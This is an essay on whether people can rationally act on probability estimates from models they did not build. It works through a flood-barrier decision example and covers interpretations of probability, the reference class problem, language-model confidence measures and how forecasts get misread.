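# Whether users can rationally act on uncertainty estimates that they did not build

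## The question, and an argument for answering no

People regularly act on probabilities from models they did not build. A council closes a riverside road because a forecasting centre puts the chance of flooding at 30%. A bank turns down a loan because of a credit score, and a doctor orders another scan after reading the confidence that an AI system attached to its diagnosis. The modeller is the person or team whose choices produced the model and the uncertainty attached to its output. The user is anyone who makes a decision based on that output without having built the model. *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* (Bird, Williamson and Leonelli, 2023) applies the term "modeller" broadly, both to a data scientist fitting data on a laptop and to the developers of a general-purpose AI system.

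Users of an uncertainty estimate rarely know much about how it was produced. Can they still rationally act on it, and if so, what must they and the modeller understand first? The question is practical as well as philosophical. *Beyond Quantification*, a paper on language models in medicine, teaching and law, describes a significant research effort to make these systems attach probabilities to what they tell professionals. That effort rests on the assumption that professionals can use the probabilities sensibly.

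A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is, and the probabilities of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must happen, add up to 1. (People have long disputed whether such a number describes a person's state of mind or a feature of the world.) A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on the same scale, so someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. For example, the probability of a flood given a storm surge may be far higher than on an ordinary night. The expected loss of an option is the average of the losses it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% probability happen.

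### The flood barrier

Suppose an official decides before each high tide whether to raise a town's movable flood barrier. Raising it costs 20 units of money, and a flood with the barrier down costs 100. The barrier always holds, so a flood with it up adds no further cost.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier raised | 20 | 20 |
| Barrier left down | 100 | 0 |

With the barrier up, the town pays 20 whether or not there is a flood. With the barrier down, it pays 100 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of a flood is *p*, its expected loss is *p* × 100. The barrier is worth raising when this exceeds 20, which happens when *p* is above 0.2. The official's decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting, is therefore 0.2. Tonight a model that she did not build gives 0.3. If 0.3 is the right number to use,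 leaving the barrier down has an expected loss of 30, and she should spend the 20 to raise it.

Meteorologists have used this model since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the general rule that users should act when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. This ratio varies widely between users. The published estimates he collects include 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, so a 10% chance of the weather each one worries about would justify protecting the orchard but not gritting the roads. Forecasters can't pick the threshold without knowing the user's costs, so the work seems to divide cleanly, with the modeller supplying the probability and the user supplying the stakes.

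As Richardson notes, the rule assumes that losses can be expressed as numbers and that the user cares only about her average expense over the long run. Many users care more about avoiding ruin. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. A user who wants to minimise expected loss should tolerate false alarms on about 8% of the days when nothing happens, while a user who wants to limit very large monthly totals should tolerate them on about 23%. An official who fears a catastrophic year more than a mediocre average would likewise raise the barrier at probabilities somewhat below 0.2. This matters little to the present question, since she needs a probability either way.

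What she would do without a model also matters. Suppose the town's records show floods on one high tide in ten. Stephenson shows that a user who knows only this base rate does best by always protecting if it exceeds her threshold and never protecting if it falls short. Here 0.1 is below 0.2, so she would never raise the barrier. Now suppose she has a calibrated model. Over forty high tides, it gives 0.3 on ten, about three of which bring floods, and roughly 0.03 on the other thirty, about one of which brings a flood. Never raising the barrier costs the town 400 over the forty tides, and always raising it costs 800. Raising it only on the ten tides with the high figure costs 300, made up of 200 for the barrier and 100 for the one flood that gets through.

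So the official loses something by refusing to use the model. But the saving depends on the model being calibrated. If floods followed only 15% of the occasions on which the model gave 0.3, the true expected loss on those nights would be 15, and raising the barrier would waste money on average. The threshold applies to the probability of a flood, so the official can go wrong by applying it to the model's number when the two differ.

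### The argument

The case for a negative answer runs as follows.

1. Rational action under uncertainty uses probabilities that the agent holds as her own.
2. Another's probability becomes her own only if she knows what it means and has good reason to adopt it.
3. With complex AI systems, users, and often modellers too, lack that knowledge or those reasons.
4. So users cannot rationally act on the estimates of such systems.

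The first premise is close to orthodoxy. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's summary of the Bayesian position, on which you use probabilities to describe your uncertainty about every unknown quantity, assign a number to the worth of each consequence to you, and choose the act with the best expectation under *those* probabilities. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* states more directly that the probabilities represent the agent's own degree of belief that an outcome will occur. Suppose the official has read the model's 0.3 but remains only 10% confident of a flood. If she raises the barrier anyway, then by her own estimate she is spending 20 to avert an expected loss of 10. She may have other reasons to raise it, perhaps to protect herself from blame, but averting the flood isn't a sufficient reason.

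There is a further argument that she can't simply keep two sets of books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a principle that ties belief to betting: with a credence of 0.3 in some claim, it is acceptable to pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Raising the barrier is a purchase of just this kind, 20 paid for protection worth 100 if the flood comes. Imagine that the official uses the model's 0.3 when she buys tickets on a flood, and her own 0.9 when she buys tickets on there being no flood. She pays $30 for one and $90 for the other. Exactly one of them pays out, so she has spent $120 to receive $100, and has lost $20 whatever the river does. The probabilities behind her decisions need to fit together, and a figure that she borrows for one decision while disbelieving it everywhere else won't fit. (The link between credence and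 betting isn't airtight. The same entry mentions a person who so loathes the anxiety of a bet that she rightly refuses good ones.)

The chief source for the second premise is Bird and colleagues. They hold that someone who acts on a modeller's uncertainty has to adopt it as her own, and that this is justifiable only if she and the modeller share an understanding of what the probabilities mean, including whether they express the modeller's own uncertainty or measure some property of the world. They draw on the statistician J. Q. Smith, who holds that the probabilities in a justified decision must come from "you or an expert you trust". In *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2012), the statistician Rougier and the climate scientist Crucifix reach much the same conclusion about advice to governments. Their example is an official who needs to know how high the water in the Thames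 Estuary might rise by 2100. They propose that her expert is someone whose judgements she accepts as her own, and that she must be able to defend her choice of expert to an auditor.

A user must know what the number means and, separately, have reason to adopt it. Our official might trust the forecasters but misread them, taking their 0.3 for the chance of a flood at her quay when it is the chance of one somewhere in the county. Or she might know which event they mean but have no reason to think they are good at predicting it. A subtler problem arises when the probability is conditional. Rougier and Crucifix complain that climate scientists often give their results "assuming that the simulator is correct", and sometimes admit to the assumption only after things have gone wrong. A probability of 0.3 given that the simulator is correct is of little use to someone who has to decide tonight and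 has no idea how likely the simulator is to be correct.

The third premise is about practice, and it introduces the problem of complexity. Bird and colleagues write that in most cases involving AI, even the modellers don't understand well the judgements that give their probabilities meaning, let alone the users. They base this on their experience as practitioners, not on a survey, so "most" deserves some caution. Their point about the size of the task is harder to dispute. They ask whether anyone can stand behind all of the statements such a system makes, even where modeller and user agree on what a probability is. The difficulty is older than today's AI. Rougier and Crucifix count more than a hundred uncertain parameters in a high-resolution climate simulator, and describe runs that depend on poorly documented scripts passed from one scientist to another. They conclude that no single scientist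 can own such a simulator.

Uncertainty estimates also leave some uncertainty out. French argues that probability can't capture every uncertainty in an analysis, though as a Bayesian of fifty years he would dearly like it to. How well a model fits the world is itself a matter of judgement, he says, and the modeller can't put a figure on all of it. He wants users to be told what the analysis has left out. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) makes a related point about professional work, with the example of a physician unsure whether it is appropriate to document possible domestic abuse. Her uncertainty has real consequences, and it isn't obvious that a percentage could express it. A user who can't tell how much an estimate leaves out has less reason to take it at face value.

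The three premises support the conclusion only for the users the third premise covers. A flat "cannot" would require that users always lack the knowledge or the reasons, not just that they often do. If some users of some complex systems have what the second premise requires, the argument does not apply to them. It also matters whether users can acquire what they lack. An official who doesn't know what 0.3 means could, in some cases, call the forecasters and ask.

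An official who accepts the conclusion must still decide what to do, because leaving the barrier down is also a choice, with 100 at stake. She falls back on what she has, which in our example is the town's record of one flood in ten high tides. She therefore never raises the barrier and pays 400, where a user of the calibrated model would have paid 300. A defender of the argument can answer the objection that a standard of rationality that predictably costs people money has something wrong with it. We stipulated that the model was calibrated, but the official was never told. If she had good evidence of its calibration, she would arguably have the reason to adopt the figure that the third premise says she lacks. The central question is what she can know about the model from the outside, and whether that is enough.

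Bird and colleagues do not draw the conclusion. They call shared understanding and ownership (the statisticians' word for adopting an estimate as one's own) a "bare minimum for ethical use of AI", which is a condition for using such systems well, not a proof that nobody can. Where meeting the condition looks too hard, they say, we might ask whether one should ever use the system, and under what conditions it is safe. This is much weaker than the fourth step above. It is also a claim about ethics, while the fourth step is about rationality. An official might act rationally given what she believes and still owe the townspeople a better account of why she believed it.

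Each premise has a main reply. The reply to the first is that a user can use the model's figure without adopting it. She can treat it as evidence and revise her own credence by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for such revisions, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Use of Experts & Bayes' Theorem* applies to expert opinions. The reply to the second comes from *Deference Done Better*, in which the philosophers Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) defend the view that deferring to an expert means preferring to have decisions made with the expert's opinions instead of your own. You could have that preference about tomorrow's weather while knowing almost nothing about how forecasters work. Bird and colleagues reply to the third that a modeller doesn't have to believe everything a complex system outputs, only her own judgements about the few quantities on which the decision depends, and they offer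 a method for reaching those judgements, called posterior belief assessment.

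## What a stated probability can mean

The argument's second premise requires the official to know what the model's 0.3 means. If she phoned the forecasting centre to ask, she could get any of five answers, each a claim about something different.

The forecaster might tell her that three in ten high tides in conditions like tonight's flood the town. She could compare this claim about frequency with the town's records. But *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes the proportion of floods in a finite set of cases, which anyone can count, from the limit that the proportion would approach if such cases went on forever. If the forecaster means the limit, no record can settle his claim, and he could be right even if five of the next ten such tides flood the town.

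He might instead mean that he is 30% confident. Whether his statement is true then depends on his state of mind, not on whether the town floods. If he thinks the chance is 10% but announces 30% to be on the safe side, his statement is false.

Perhaps 30 of the centre's 100 simulator runs ended with water over the quay. Anyone can check that count, but it only describes the simulator's runs. Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, complains about a 2005 newspaper editorial that put the chance of the Gulf Stream shutting down above 50%. He doubts that any climate scientist had done the analysis needed to support this, which would include judging how far the real climate might differ from the simulator. The percentage also depends on which runs are included. The centre could raise its 30% to 50% by adding runs with stormier settings, without any change in tonight's tide. Rougier and Crucifix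 want scientists to design a set of runs that spans the plausible settings of the simulator. They compare using whatever runs already exist to surveying the next 100 people who pass a lamp-post.

The 0.3 might instead measure how strongly the available evidence supports a flood, regardless of what anyone believes. This is the logical interpretation of probability, under which the figure is true if correct reasoning from that evidence leads only to 0.3. For a die, the symmetry of the faces might determine the probability. Rougier and Crucifix find it hard to see what principle would determine it for the highest water level in the Thames Estuary in 2100, and our official's quay has no obvious symmetries either.

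Finally, 0.3 may just be a score that software computed from the tide table and the wind forecast. A score can be useful without being a probability. A program that returned 0.31 before every flood and 0.30 before every dry night would separate flood nights from dry ones perfectly, but an official who compared its scores with her threshold of 0.2 would raise the barrier every night.

Philosophers disagree about whether probability is a single concept. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, thinks it better to treat the interpretations as dealing with separate subjects. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, meaning a choice of which features of a situation to record and a rule for turning them into a number. Even the odds at a roulette wheel depend on such a choice, which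 is usually to consider only the wheel's symmetry. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than symmetry alone allows, and used it in casinos. Höltgen may well be right about where probabilities come from, but the official would still need to know what would count against the probability she was given, and that depends on which answer the forecaster gives.

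### One network, two kinds of probability

She can't always find out by inspecting the model. Bird and colleagues show this with a neural network classifier, a statistical model with many adjustable parameters that takes in the features of a case and returns a probability for each possible class. Suppose the cases are high tides, the classes are "flood" and "no flood", and the network's structure is fixed. The modeller can fit the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the past data most probable. Another option is to start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the modeller's beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and update it by Bayes' theorem.

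Both versions use the same probability model, but Bird and colleagues call the resulting probabilities "foundationally different". Broadly, maximum likelihood estimates how often floods occur among tides with identical features, while the version with a prior gives the modeller's own uncertainty.

Suppose that ten past tides had exactly tonight's readings, and three of them brought floods. Maximum likelihood gives 3/10, or 0.3. A modeller whose prior is equivalent to twenty earlier tides with two floods would combine those with the data and get 5/30, or about 0.17, which is below the official's threshold. With a weaker prior or a longer record, the two figures would be nearly the same, but the first would still be an estimated frequency and the second the modeller's credence. An official who knows that she has an estimated frequency can ask how many tides went into it and whether anyone has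 dredged the river since. If she has a credence, she also needs to know what the modeller believed at the start.

The version with a prior is itself ambiguous. The modeller may think that there is a true frequency of floods for such tides and be expressing uncertainty about it, or she may think that no such frequency exists and be expressing uncertainty only about tonight's tide. According to Bird and colleagues, this depends on what she intends, so the official would have to ask her.

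A modeller can also adjust the network until it scores well at sorting past tides correctly, without writing down a probability model. She still judges which mistakes matter when she chooses the score, and by using the network tonight she treats tonight's tide as exchangeable with the past ones. Tides are exchangeable for her if the probability she gives to a sequence of them depends on how many were floods and not on their order.

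### Betting rates and mind projection

Exchangeability comes from the work of Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief. He turned the link between belief and betting into a definition, so that giving a flood a probability of 0.3 means being willing to bet on it at the corresponding odds. The definition works for events that happen only once, and it makes clear what a stated probability means. Rougier and Crucifix like having it to fall back on, though they don't judge every probability by it. They suggest asking anyone who offers a probability whether they would bet at that rate, since "the answer could be very revealing".

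De Finetti proved a theorem, which Dawid explains, that connects a forecaster's betting rate to how often the river floods. If you regard a long series of tides as exchangeable, you are committed to believing that the proportion of floods will approach a limit, and to using that limit as your probability for each tide if you learn it. So people who think that probability is only belief can often talk just as frequentists do. But the commitment lasts only as long as you judge the tides exchangeable. Once the official hears that tonight's wind is exceptional, the overall frequency is no longer the right probability for tonight.

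Goldstein gives an example of how much such judgements can matter. Joan says that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and Harry says that he can foresee coin flips. Each is right nine times out of ten, which a pure guesser would manage about 1% of the time. The data and the statistical model are the same for both, yet Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan and not by Harry. To illustrate why this is reasonable, if all success rates are equally likely in advance for someone who isn't guessing, nine out of ten is about nine times as probable for that person as for a guesser. An observer who starts out 50% confident in Joan's ability then ends up about 90% confident, while one who gives Harry's ability a one in a million chance ends up at about nine in a million.

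Rougier and Crucifix think that only the personal interpretation can cover all our uncertainty about the future climate, because most of it comes from gaps in knowledge that research could fill. Their argument is strongest for one-off outcomes like the water level in 2100. High tides come about twice a day, so frequencies are more useful to our official than to a climate adviser.

They also accuse climate scientists of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, which is to treat a statement about one's own knowledge as a statement about nature. "The uncertainty is 0.3" sounds like "the water is three metres deep", as if someone had gone out and measured it. Rougier and Crucifix find the fallacy throughout the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2010 guidance on uncertainty, which never defined probability. (Jaynes himself favoured the logical interpretation,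 so one needn't agree with de Finetti to take the point.)

A less obvious form of the fallacy is to call a judgement an assumption. Scientists may assume that the ocean behaves like a slightly simpler ocean whose equations they can solve. This is a claim about the ocean that can be more or less accurate. But Rougier and Crucifix deny that anyone can *assume* that the highest level in the Thames Estuary in 2100 has a bell-shaped distribution. There will be one highest level, and the bell curve represents somebody's uncertainty about it. The honest wording is that the scientist judges the curve a suitable description of what she doesn't know. This is clumsier, but the official can see from it that a person made the judgement and can be asked for reasons.

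### A probability for one night

Even a reliable frequency describes a class of tides, but the official has to decide about a single tide. Suppose that floods have followed 12% of spring tides, 25% of tides with a northerly gale and 6% of tides in October. Tonight's tide is an October spring tide with a northerly gale. The reference class problem is that these classes give three different probabilities for the same tide, some above her threshold and some below it.

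*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's solution, which is to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. Only a handful of past tides may match tonight's in every respect that the town recorded, and none will match it in all respects, recorded or not. Sometimes there is also no single narrowest class. In one of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his chance of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail this one. Either estimate is defensible for someone who knows nothing else, but the two will usually differ, and neither uses all the information in a full table of students and exams.

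The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with certain mutations. He thinks that a risk is always relative to some body of information, and that there is no objective individual risk for a forecaster to get right or wrong. Höltgen agrees that the doctors had not discovered a hidden fact about Jolie's body, but thinks she was entitled to call 87% her own risk, provided we remember that it depends on the method that produced it.

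Switching to another interpretation of probability may not avoid the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) distinguishes whether a correct class exists from how anyone would find it, and reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation faces some version of the problem. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023), Hájek compares the problem to a difficulty for the logical interpretation. The right class should reflect all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless we already have some probabilities.

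Höltgen denies that there is a problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of events, so users should pick one that can be expected to be calibrated on the set they care about. This advice is sensible for an official who will make the same choice hundreds of times, but it helps much less with a decision like Jolie's. Höltgen admits that expecting calibration over a few grave decisions is unrealistic, though a good past record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction.

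### Two good models, two answers

The same difficulty arises when the official has two models. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods of predicting medical risk can give the same person very different figures because they use different risk factors. This can also happen with floods if one model uses the forecast storm surge and another uses the river level. In this example, we have records of 400 high tides.

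| Conditions | Tides | Floods | Surge model | River model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High surge, high river | 40 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High surge, low river | 60 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Low surge, high river | 60 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Low surge, low river | 240 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Each model gives a 0.30 probability of flooding for 100 tides, 30 of which bring floods, and 0.03 for the other 300, 10 of which do. The models are equally accurate and, apart from rounding, perfectly calibrated. But on a night with a high surge and a low river, one gives 0.30 and the other 0.03, so the official would raise the barrier if using the first and leave it down if using the second.

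*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that two people who accept the same data can't keep disagreeing substantially over many cases. They can collect the cases where one model gives much higher probabilities than the other, and compare both models' predictions with what happened. The models predict different averages for that group, so at least one must be wrong. They correct it for those cases, which always makes it more accurate, and repeat the process until the models almost agree. In our example, six of the 60 tides with a high surge and a low river brought floods, or 10%, so both models were wrong about them. The official should leave the barrier down on such nights.

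Roth and colleagues emphasise that this procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. When both the surge and the river are high, floods follow 60% of the time, but both models give 0.30, so comparing them would never expose the error. The procedure also needs plenty of data and may leave a few cases unresolved. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still differ, and suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts. Even models that nearly agree may support different decisions, since 0.19 and 0.21 lie on opposite sides of the official's threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action.

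### Whether a language model has credences

Now suppose the official gives tonight's readings to a language model and asks whether the quay will flood. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways in which researchers derive a measure of confidence from this process. They can look up the probability of the token "Yes", ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

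A token's probability is the probability that it comes next, and turning that into the probability of a flood requires some principle. Keeling and Street try several. Using the probability of "Yes" alone ignores "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words doesn't account for the probability assigned to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for affirmative and negative words solves this problem, but ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change all of these figures.

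Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the probabilities a model gives to different phrases as measurements that need calibrating. In his illustration, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording these become 0.20 and 0.40, but the total for urgent language is still 0.60. Dixon then uses test cases to learn how such totals relate to the probability that a patient's state really is urgent, which here is 0.51. In his experiments this method did better than the percentages the same models printed, although the order of the evidence still affected the results. He doesn't claim to find any model's "true belief".

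Agreement among repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. The main one is temperature, which makes the lottery more or less random. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and that "Yes" has a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, so "Yes" comes up 90% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes their square root, and the figure falls to 63%. The model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street think that standard settings avoid this distortion, but they see no positive reason to expect the spread of answers to match a degree of belief. (A person who is 75% sure of a flood, asked a hundred times for her best guess, would say "yes" every time.)

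A model generates a stated percentage by the same random sampling as the rest of its answer, so it might give a different percentage on the next attempt. It might also give well-calibrated percentages merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Whether any of these numbers is a credence that someone holds depends partly on what credences are. Mentalists take credences to be real states of mind that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists take them to be whatever numbers make sense of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. In 2024 they judged it plausible that the models had such states, but found the evidence inconclusive. They also observed that a behaviourist would want evidence of consistent choices, which researchers were not offering.

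*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence as its credence and tests whether the model's answers fit any coherent set of credences. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models on simple tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The models' confidence ratings distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, though less well than the available information allowed. All three models also became more reluctant to answer when told that a wrong answer was risky.

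*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most direct test. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and presented the same stakes in different ways. In one set, which matches our official's threshold of 0.2, the model was told to act if the probability was above 20%, told that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest.

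For the most capable models it could. Its predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the best models, one stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of this predictive success. Weaker models were much less coherent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. These results somewhat weaken Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence, at least for strong models on problems like these, because the probability a model states is closely tied to what it then chooses. This is good evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of it and still deny that the models believe anything.

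If a stated probability expresses a credence, that credence may not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two less capable models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The official could therefore open two conversations with the same system and get two different but internally consistent opinions about tonight's tide.

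Höltgen would say that she doesn't need the probability to be anyone's belief, since a simple machine can take measurements and make good decisions from calibrated predictions without believing anything. Bird and colleagues interpret a system's probabilities through the judgements and intentions of its modellers. That approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the developers who trained it have probably never heard of her quay and have no credence about it.

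## When modeller and user mean the same thing

The staff of a flood forecasting centre have the official's quay in mind, unlike the developers of a language model. The official and the staff mean the same thing by a probability if they agree on four things: which event it is about, which background conditions it is conditional on, what kind of probability it is and, where the bulletin uses a word such as "unlikely", which numbers the word covers. In each row of this table, they differ on only one of these, and she makes the wrong decision about the barrier.

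| Where they differ | What the forecaster means | What the official understands | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.3 that at least one of the next three tides floods the quay, or about 0.11 for each | 0.3 for tonight's tide | She raises the barrier, paying 20 to avert an expected loss of 11 |
| Background conditions | 0.1 if the sluice upstream works, or 0.25 allowing for its failures | 0.1 whatever the sluice does | She leaves the barrier down, risking an expected loss of 25 to save 20 |
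| Kind of probability | 30 of 100 simulator runs flood the quay, but his own credence is 0.15 | His credence is 0.3 | She raises the barrier, paying 20 to avert an expected loss of 15 |
| Range of a word | "Unlikely" covers anything up to a third, and tonight's figure is 0.3 | "Unlikely" means less than 0.1 | She leaves the barrier down, risking an expected loss of 30 to save 20 |

The 0.11 is based on the assumption that the three tides are independent, so the chance of all three staying dry is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.7. The 0.25 comes from a sluice that fails on 30% of nights, with floods on 60% of those nights and 10% of the others (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1).

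A misunderstanding does no harm if both readings fall on the same side of the user's threshold. An orchard grower who protects her trees once the probability reaches 0.05 would protect them at either 0.11 or 0.3. So the argument's second premise is too strong if it requires users to understand everything that a modeller means. The official needs only to understand enough to tell whether the probability of the event she cares about is above 0.2.

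### How people misread forecasts

Many people misunderstand which event a forecast probability refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase means, using both a list of options and an open question. The standard answer is that rain follows on three out of ten days with weather like today's. A majority gave this answer only in New York. People in each of the European cities judged it the least appropriate option, preferring "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), citing the psychologist Susan Joslyn, reports the same two mistakes among Americans.

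Someone who reads the figure as a share of the day assumes that it will rain. If our official read flood forecasts this way, she would think a flood was certain at any figure above zero, and would pay 20 for the barrier even when the forecast was 0.05.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* attributes confusion about rain forecasts to the event rather than the number, because people have a feeling for what 70% means but don't know what it is 70% of. In the United States, it says, the figure is the chance of a measurable amount of rain at the weather station. Gigerenzer and colleagues counted a slightly different answer as correct, one that includes a mere trace of rain. If specialists differ over the details, the public can hardly be expected to guess them, but forecasters can easily fix this by naming the event in a few words.

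Background conditions are harder to state briefly. Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *From scientific models to decisions*, interviewed 17 scientists who model natural hazards in New Zealand and 15 people who make decisions about emergencies there. One scientist explained that a flood model needs the shape of the river bed, which for some rivers is known only at certain cross-sections, so the modeller has to fill in the rest. Another said the modelling chain contains so many uncertainties that it is nearly impossible to work out what they are at the end. The decision-makers were more interested in practical implications, and one wanted scientists to explain what those would be for a given level of uncertainty. The interviews show that the two groups had different priorities, but they didn't test whether anyone had misread a forecast. Still, if the official's quay lies between two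 cross-sections, her 0.3 depends partly on somebody's guess about the river bed, and she couldn't learn that from the number alone.

Forecasters seldom say which kind of probability they are giving, but their grammar may indicate it. "I am 30% certain" sounds like a report of the speaker's state of mind, while "it is 30% certain" sounds like a fact about the river. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) ran two experiments on which form speakers choose and two on what hearers infer from it. Speakers used "I" more often for high probabilities and for outcomes that someone could know. Hearers judged experts more knowledgeable, and lay speakers less knowledgeable, when they said "I am" rather than "it is".

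Juanchich and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Løhre and Teigen, who asked how probable success should be before a doctor recommends a new treatment. People wanted about 60% when the statement was impersonal and 69% when it began with "I". A similar gap near the official's threshold could lead her to raise the barrier for one wording of 0.25 and leave it down for another. Psychologists disagree about whether the pronoun marks where the uncertainty comes from or only how subjective the statement is. So hearers respond to the wording, but these experiments don't establish that they infer the kind of probability the speaker meant.

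In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he told one reader he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The reader was shaken, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what they had meant. According to Issues in Science and Technology, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but meant different odds by it, so there was no single meaning for a reader to share.

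Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. One solution is to publish a scale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has one that assigns a range of probabilities to each of its terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested it on members of the public in 24 countries, and reported in 2014 that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

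If experts don't state a probability, people may infer one from their tone. Before a 2005 meeting about avian flu, researchers asked the participants how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the technology experts had noticed how worried their colleagues were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the participants expected about 15% of those infected to die, so even a 10% chance was enough to cause worry. An official who made this mistake would count the loss of 100 twice, once in her threshold of 0.2 and again by raising the probability because the loss is large.

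### The UK's 2009 climate projections

A modeller can publish a definition and still leave users unsure what the numbers mean. The UK's 2009 climate projections (UKCP09) gave probabilities for changes in temperature, rainfall and other quantities up to the end of the century, for areas about 25 kilometres across. A council could consult them before deciding how high to build a flood wall.

The events were fairly clear, and the background conditions were stated. Each set of probabilities assumed one of three scenarios for future emissions, but UKCP09 didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves. Suppose the chance of water topping the wall is 0.1 with low emissions, 0.2 with medium and 0.4 with high. The council can't combine these into a single probability until it decides how likely each scenario is. If it thinks they are equally likely, the combined probability is about 0.23.

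The main problem was the kind of probability. Goldstein's *Does Bayes Theorem Work?* quotes the definition from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. The Met Office warns that its probabilities differ from those in a game of chance. They express how strongly the evidence supports each outcome, "as generated by the UKCP09 methodology". This resembles the logical interpretation of probability, except that another methodology might produce a different figure from the same evidence. The Met Office then calls the probabilities "subjective", which normally means that they are somebody's degrees of belief, but it doesn't say whose.

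Goldstein holds that a subjective probability always belongs to a particular person, so we should speak of Anne's or Bob's probability of rapid climate change, never of *the* probability. He complains that the probabilities from complex analyses are almost never any individual's judgements. A council that wanted to find out whether anyone would bet at UKCP09's rates would not know whom to ask. Goldstein says that at least one knowledgeable person should assert the probability, after a careful analysis that other experts can inspect.

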